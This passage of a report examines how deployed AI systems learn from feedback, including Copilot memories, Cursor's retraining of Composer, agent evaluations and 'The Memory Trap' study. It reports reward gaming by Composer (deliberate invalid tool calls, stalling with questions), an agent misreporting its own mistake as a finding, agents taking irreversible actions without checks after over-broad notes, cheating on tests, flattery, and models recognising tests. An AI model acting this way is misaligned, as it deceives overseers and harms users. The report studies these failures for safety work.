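The fixed cost is mostly the engineering team. The formula was applied to work that computer vision could technically do in the United States. If every firm has to build its own systems, automation makes economic sense for tasks that account for 10.8% of the pay for this work. If all the firms in an industry group share a system, the figure is 96.7%. The higher figure assumes that one system suits every firm's version of a task, which Patel doubts. Both estimates are for models that engineers fine-tune for each task.

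A general model can avoid much of this expense. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) compared Google's Gemini with a specialised image detector trained on labelled pictures. The detector was right 91.2% of the time, about 23 percentage points more often than Gemini. But across 100,000 images, Gemini cost less per correct answer, and most organisations would never process enough images for the labelling to pay off. So a firm that can tolerate the extra mistakes can already rely on a general model's prior knowledge instead of collecting feedback.

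### Using early signs of slow results

A company can sometimes predict the final result from an early sign instead of waiting for it. For example, it can use whether customers open an email to predict whether they will still be buying a year later. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a surrogate index as a prediction of the long-run outcome from such short-term measures.

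*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index of this kind against revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. But choosing customers by their actual revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. The early data were useful only with a good model of what they predicted, and to build such a model, somebody must already have waited for long-term results.

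An imperfect index can still be useful. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighs the loss of reliability. In the sales case, if an early sign were available after a week, five rounds would take 35 days instead of 150, but the company would learn only later whether the prediction was right.

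Catalini and his co-authors give experience a similar role. In their economic model, the cost of checking a piece of work is

wage × delay ÷ experience

because an experienced person can often judge how something will turn out without waiting. The saving disappears if experts' wages rise faster than their experience. Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating junior work could leave fewer people with the experience to check it. They regard human checking, rather than intelligence, as the binding constraint on an economy full of AI agents. This is a theoretical argument, and the formula's exact form is an assumption.

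### Noisy and misleading feedback

The model treats every item of feedback as equally informative, but customers' decisions are noisy. Suppose one sales pitch persuades 10% of customers and another persuades 20%. By the usual statistical standards, the company needs about 200 customers for each pitch to tell them apart. If the second pitch persuades only 12%, the company needs about 3,800 for each. A company that contacts 500 customers a month would need over 15 months for that comparison. Noise also affects training directly. In the Berkeley comparison of update methods, for example, share prices rewarded the wrong reasoning.

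More data can't correct feedback that measures the wrong thing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves an early indicator but worsens the final result. For example, 900 loyal customers might each spend £10 more after a new offer, while 100 wavering customers each spend £5 less and then leave. Spending rises by £8,500 in the first month, so a system that learned from monthly sales would keep the offer.

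A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, failed for a related reason. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

### Rare failures

A system may learn a rule from 20 examples, but 20 examples are too few to show that it is reliable. Even if it gets all 20 right, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. In general, n trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 correct results in a row. At 30 seconds each, providing the 20 labels takes ten minutes, but checking 30,000 results would take 250 hours, and few-example learning does not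 reduce that time.

How much this matters depends on the harm a mistake can do. The office can correct a timber invoice recorded under the wrong site, so it could start using the assistant after 20 examples. A self-driving car has to cope with rare events from the start, such as Prospect magazine's example of a box falling off a lorry ahead.

People don't pass 30,000 tests before starting a job either. Employers may accept this partly because human mistakes are familiar. A commenter on Patel's December essay notes that calculus students tend to misunderstand the same things, so teachers can warn them in advance, while AI systems' mistakes are harder to predict.

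Developers can partly replace testing with forecasts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually answered safely. The highest probability in a sample rose predictably with the number of questions, so they could forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Such a forecast is less useful if real users ask kinds of questions that the test left out.

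Pooling helps more with rare failures than with common lessons. Patel expects diminishing returns from running more copies, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less. But an office with 50 jobs a day would wait about 55 years, on average, for a problem that occurs once in a million jobs. A thousand such offices would together see it about every 20 days. Privacy limits this benefit, since firms may not want to share their records with an AI company, and the law may forbid hospitals from sharing theirs.

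### Changing conditions

All these calculations assume that what the system learned stays true. If the market changes every 180 days, a strategy that takes 150 days to learn is useful for only 30 days. If it changes every 120 days, the strategy is out of date before the company has finished learning it, so even perfect retention doesn't help.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the harm from delay depends on whether conditions can change. When each option's chances of success stay the same, delay adds a fixed amount to the learner's losses. A company that makes 20 offers a day and waits 30 days for results makes 600 offers before it learns anything, but it incurs the resulting loss roughly once. When conditions can change in any way, including the worst possible one, delay multiplies the losses. A slow learner in a changing market therefore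 falls behind repeatedly, and the company may do better with a cruder strategy that it can learn in one round.

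## What systems in use show about learning from feedback

Most of what companies have published about products that learn from use concerns programming assistants. Users respond to suggested code within minutes or hours, so these products rarely face delays like the 30-day trials in the sales example. Much of what an assistant needs to know about a project is also in the code itself. Learning from use should therefore be easier in programming than in most other jobs, including those in the accounts office.

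### Notes and searchable history in Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it also changed how Codex, its programming agent, handles a full context. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains that repeated compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. Astra now keeps notes that carry over between contexts, and the earlier contexts stay searchable. If Astra needs a test result that it never wrote down, it can search the old messages.

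This could prevent the kind of loss that Hou and colleagues warned about, where a summary keeps a result and drops the reason for it. If the accounts assistant's notes contained only "charge this supplier's timber to the site", it could search for the conversation in which someone mentioned the tax adviser. But it would do so only if something indicated that the note was incomplete, and a short note with no qualifications gives little sign of that.

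At launch the feature was experimental and users had to switch it on, though OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. OpenAI published no comparison of Astra with and without the feature. It did report that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding particular items in very long texts. On texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%.

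OpenAI also says Astra can ask a question in Codex and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes a sensible assumption on minor matters but waits on important ones. A new clerk learns much of an office's unwritten knowledge by asking questions in the same way.

### Copilot's shared memories

Many programming agents read a file of instructions that people keep with a project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, also writes lessons for itself. An agent that discovers something useful can save it as a "memory", with a reason and the lines of code that support it (GitHub, 2026). Suppose an experienced developer changes a version number in three files at once. The agent reviewing the change can infer that the three numbers have to match. If a newer colleague later changes only one of them, the agent can point out the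 other two.

At the start of each session, the harness puts the project's most recent memories into the agent's prompt, with instructions to check the cited lines before relying on them. If the code contradicts a memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If a memory proves accurate and useful, the agent should save it again with a new date. GitHub (2026) announced in January that memories expire after 28 days, so that old ones don't mislead the agent. In March, GitHub turned the feature on for individual subscribers unless they opt out (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

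GitHub compared agents with and without memories on developers' everyday work. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories, compared with 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the code review agent's comments was 77% with memories and 75% without. GitHub reports that differences like these would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

This is the best field evidence that learning helped, because the comparison group used the same kind of agent without the memories. It also shows some learning from very few examples, since a single change to three files can create a memory. However, an accepted change can contain mistakes. GitHub doesn't say how many changes the test covered, or whether the benefit grew as memories accumulated.

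The method suits programming better than accounting, because an agent can check a memory about code against the code, but it couldn't tell from the ledger whether the tax adviser still wants timber charged to the site. The expiry date is also a problem for rules that are rarely used. The timber rule would probably survive because the assistant would use and renew it every week, but a rule for the annual tax return would expire about eleven months before anyone needed it again.

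### Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle

Cursor goes beyond notes and changes the weights of its programming model, Composer, in response to what users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into scores.
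3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests and releases it if no ability has become significantly worse.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 in March 2026 with a comparison group. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates for the first two measures and doesn't say how many cycles produced these gains, so outsiders can't work out how much each cycle contributes.

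Jackson and colleagues say that the scores are noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. An office that handles 50 invoices a day, at 200 tokens each, would take about 270 years to produce a billion tokens. Tokens aren't the same as items of feedback, and Cursor doesn't say how many user responses a cycle includes, but an earlier Cursor model gives an idea of the scale. That model predicts a programmer's next edit, and Cursor trained it on which suggestions users accepted. It handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

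Cursor's cycle shows that frequent weight updates can improve a commercial product without obvious damage to its other abilities. It doesn't show that a model can learn from a few examples, because the model learns from a vast number of interactions pooled across users. One firm's timber rule would hardly affect the updated model. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but each would have far less data to learn from.

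Composer also learned to get better scores without doing better work. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when a task looked likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by penalizing these requests. At one point, Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Monitoring showed that it was editing less and less, so Cursor changed the scoring to stop this.

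An accounts assistant that learned from returned invoices could develop a similar habit: it might pass every difficult invoice to a clerk, which would make its record look excellent. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in simulations, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. This works only when users notice the problem and the company records their complaints.

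Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, so users may respond only every few hours or less often. Each response would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished piece of work, but there would be fewer responses to train on.

### Practice in the physical world

Jackson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning works well for programming partly because programming environments are much easier to simulate accurately than a robot's surroundings. A simulated computer can run a program almost exactly as a real one does, but a simulated kitchen has to reproduce friction, wet surfaces and the way a bag deforms when a robot grips it. A robot trained in simulation may fail on whatever the simulation gets wrong.

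Robots collect feedback from physical practice more slowly. A robot that attempts a task once a minute, day and night, makes 1,440 attempts a day. It would take about 280,000 such robots to match the 400 million daily requests to Cursor's earlier model. One attempt by a robot may be more informative than one accepted line of code, but somebody has to put the objects back, repair what breaks and keep people out of the way. A method that needs pooled data on Cursor's scale would therefore be hard to use for a new physical task, and reducing the number of trials would matter much more than it does for Cursor.

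Cursor finds that even in programming, it is difficult to simulate the person using the computer, though the computer itself is easy. The accounts office would have the same problem, because its accounting software is easy to copy but the clerks who know when to break a rule would be hard to simulate.

### Where current models fall short at work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

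In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. Again, none met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two models are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch's choice of tasks accounts for part of this failure, because a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will keep producing failures. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

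*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers jobs that the company's researchers gave to agents. It estimates that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

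### Local knowledge, judgement or reliability

An agent might fail such tasks because it lacks local knowledge, because it has the information but judges badly, or because it makes occasional slips that ruin a long piece of work. More feedback would help most with the first problem.

Some of Epoch's examples point to poor judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its own results contained everything it needed to find the mistake. In November, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A system with this preference would give itself poor feedback.

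In an example closer to few-example learning, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its own graphic style and asked for a new design. The model produced a crowded chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the models' weaknesses, but they can't tell from one chart whether Fable failed to work out the style or understood it and lacked the visual skill to apply it. The designer had also learned from months or years of colleagues' comments, and the samples may not have conveyed what those comments taught.

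OpenAI's figures don't show the cause either. The code that runs its models may depend on undocumented details of its systems, in which case the agent lacks local knowledge. That code may also have more places where a small mistake makes the whole job fail. If an agent must get all 20 steps of a job right, it needs 98.8% reliability on each step to succeed 79% of the time, and 93.3% to succeed 25% of the time. A modest difference in reliability per step could therefore produce the whole gap.

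The results for longer tasks suggest that random slips are only part of the problem. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, reducing it from 46% to about 21%. Agents actually succeeded on 35% of tasks that were twice as long. Failures may therefore be concentrated in certain kinds of task, or researchers may give agents a long task only when it looks easy.

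Three experiments could distinguish these causes. To test for missing knowledge, OpenAI could give the agent the document or colleague's explanation it lacked and see whether it then succeeds. To measure reliability, OpenAI could run the same task ten times, since an agent that succeeds six times has the knowledge it needs but uses it inconsistently. OpenAI could also ask the agent to choose between a good and a bad solution, to test its judgement without requiring it to produce a solution.

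### What observation can't show without a comparison group

When an AI system succeeds more often in a workplace over time, that doesn't prove it learned from its work there. At OpenAI, both the models and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the increase in success. If the choices improved, it was the researchers who learned from experience which jobs an agent could handle.

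OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its measures of activity. According to The Rundown AI, the report's success charts left out uncertain outcomes, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power by then.

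Suppose the accounts assistant codes 70% of invoices correctly in January and 90% in June. Some of the improvement may have come from a better model released by its maker, clearer instructions from the clerks, or the firm's decision to stop using its most confusing supplier. To measure how much came from the assistant's learning, the office would have to give June's invoices to a copy of the current assistant without its memories. If the copy scored 85%, only five of the 20 percentage points would come from what the assistant had learned in the office.

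The comparison also has to match the question. GitHub's test shows that memories help Copilot, but it doesn't compare them with a well-written instruction file. Cursor's test shows the effect of retraining on all its users' data. A firm that wanted its own version would need to compare it with the shared one. Neither company tested whether its system learns a project as quickly as a new programmer does.

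### When a small permission becomes a general rule

A system can also learn too much from a few examples. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested this in *The Memory Trap* (November 2026), using agents that write notes for later sessions. In the main experiment, an agent did one of 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session with this note in its context, it faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as changing the account for a large payment.

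Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never took an irreversible step before asking the user or running an available check. With notes, they often did. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in programming, although the permission had come only from programming chores. Other harmless experiences caused different problems:

| Earlier experience | Later behaviour | Model | Without notes | With notes |
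|---|---|---|---|---|
| User waives confirmation for a minor chore | Takes a high-stakes action without the necessary check | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| The same | The same | Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 35–58% |
| User asks for kindness after a painful event | Prefers the user's poem when it is the weaker of two | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User has suffered from uncritical feedback | Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
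| Agent correctly updates out-of-date software tests | Cheats when tests contradict the instructions | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

Liang and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens. The agent may write a note that is broader than what the user said. Let c₀ be the original situation, such as a file clean-up. A careful note records "act without asking, in c₀", and a careless one records only "act without asking". Suppose acting without asking is safe in c₀ and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows its notes exactly will then do no harm with the careful note, but with the careless one it will do harm at a rate of

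P(x ≠ c₀)

which is the share of later situations x that differ from the original. If one later job in ten is a file clean-up, the agent does harm in the other nine. When a model rated 599 of the notes, it found 93% of them broader than the user's instruction.

The agent may also apply a permission too broadly even when its memory records it accurately. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving agents the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. With single actions, notes were 4 to 20 times as harmful as transcripts. But when the task was to carry out a batch of already reviewed decisions that included a harmful one, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a note or a transcript. Keeping the original record, which often helped in the tests on sequences of work tasks, therefore only partly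 solves the problem.

The theory of few-example learning explains why this is hard to avoid. "You don't need to keep asking me" is consistent with a rule about this file, all old files or everything, so the agent's choice depends on which rule it already found plausible. The same tendency to generalise would help an assistant guess the rule for bricks from the rule for timber. But in the accounts office, a clerk might tell the assistant not to ask about each rent payment. If the assistant recorded this as "don't ask about payments", it might later accept an email that changes a supplier's bank details without checking.

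The researchers simulated these tasks and chose ones that the original permission did not cover, and the software loaded every note automatically. A harness that retrieved only notes about similar jobs might do less harm. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Fable 5's notes hardly affected its cheating on the software tasks, but notes about uncritical feedback led it to report flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

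Copilot's safeguards address false memories. When GitHub planted memories that contradicted the code, the agents consistently found and corrected them. But an agent may also apply a true memory too broadly, such as "this user doesn't want confirmation", and checking the code wouldn't reveal that mistake. The scope of each preference matters a great deal because, according to GitHub, Copilot also stores users' stated or implied preferences and applies them across all their projects.

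### Testing a system that changes after release

A company usually tests a model before release and assumes the results will still hold when customers use it. Chan warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI depend on the assumption of a single, unchanging model, and that agents which keep learning would break that assumption.

*The Memory Trap* shows that testing a model with an empty memory can miss unsafe behavior. Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in under 1% of cases when its memory was empty, but with the same weights it could take them in most cases after writing one careless note. Offices whose assistants had written different notes would in effect be using different systems. Reading the notes wouldn't be enough to identify the dangerous ones, because Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how the agent behaved.

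When the weights change, each update creates a new version that needs testing. A five-hour cycle allows up to about 1,750 versions of Composer a year. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 failure takes about 30,000 trials, and the result wouldn't automatically apply to the next version. A company can run a standard set of tests on every version, as Cursor does, but thorough testing by outside experts takes far longer than five hours.

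Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each version gets about 80% of 1,000 test questions right, and each update lowers its true score by 0.2 percentage points. Chance alone would often make two such scores differ by nearly two points, so no single update would look harmful. After 24 updates, or five days at Cursor's fastest pace, the score would have fallen by almost five points. To catch this, the company has to compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one.

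Undoing a bad lesson is easier in some systems than in others. A company can save a model's weights and restore them later, but the model then loses everything it learned in between. The owner of a project on GitHub can read Copilot's memories and delete a bad one. However, deleting it doesn't reverse the changes an agent made while relying on it, or remove other memories based on those changes.

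Evaluators would therefore have to test such systems repeatedly, with realistic memories. The systems could then learn from the tests themselves. An assistant that remembers last month's questions may do better this month for that reason alone, and one that learns to recognise tests may behave differently during them. Evaluators can avoid adding to the original system's memories by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards, but the copy still has whatever the original learned about tests while in use.
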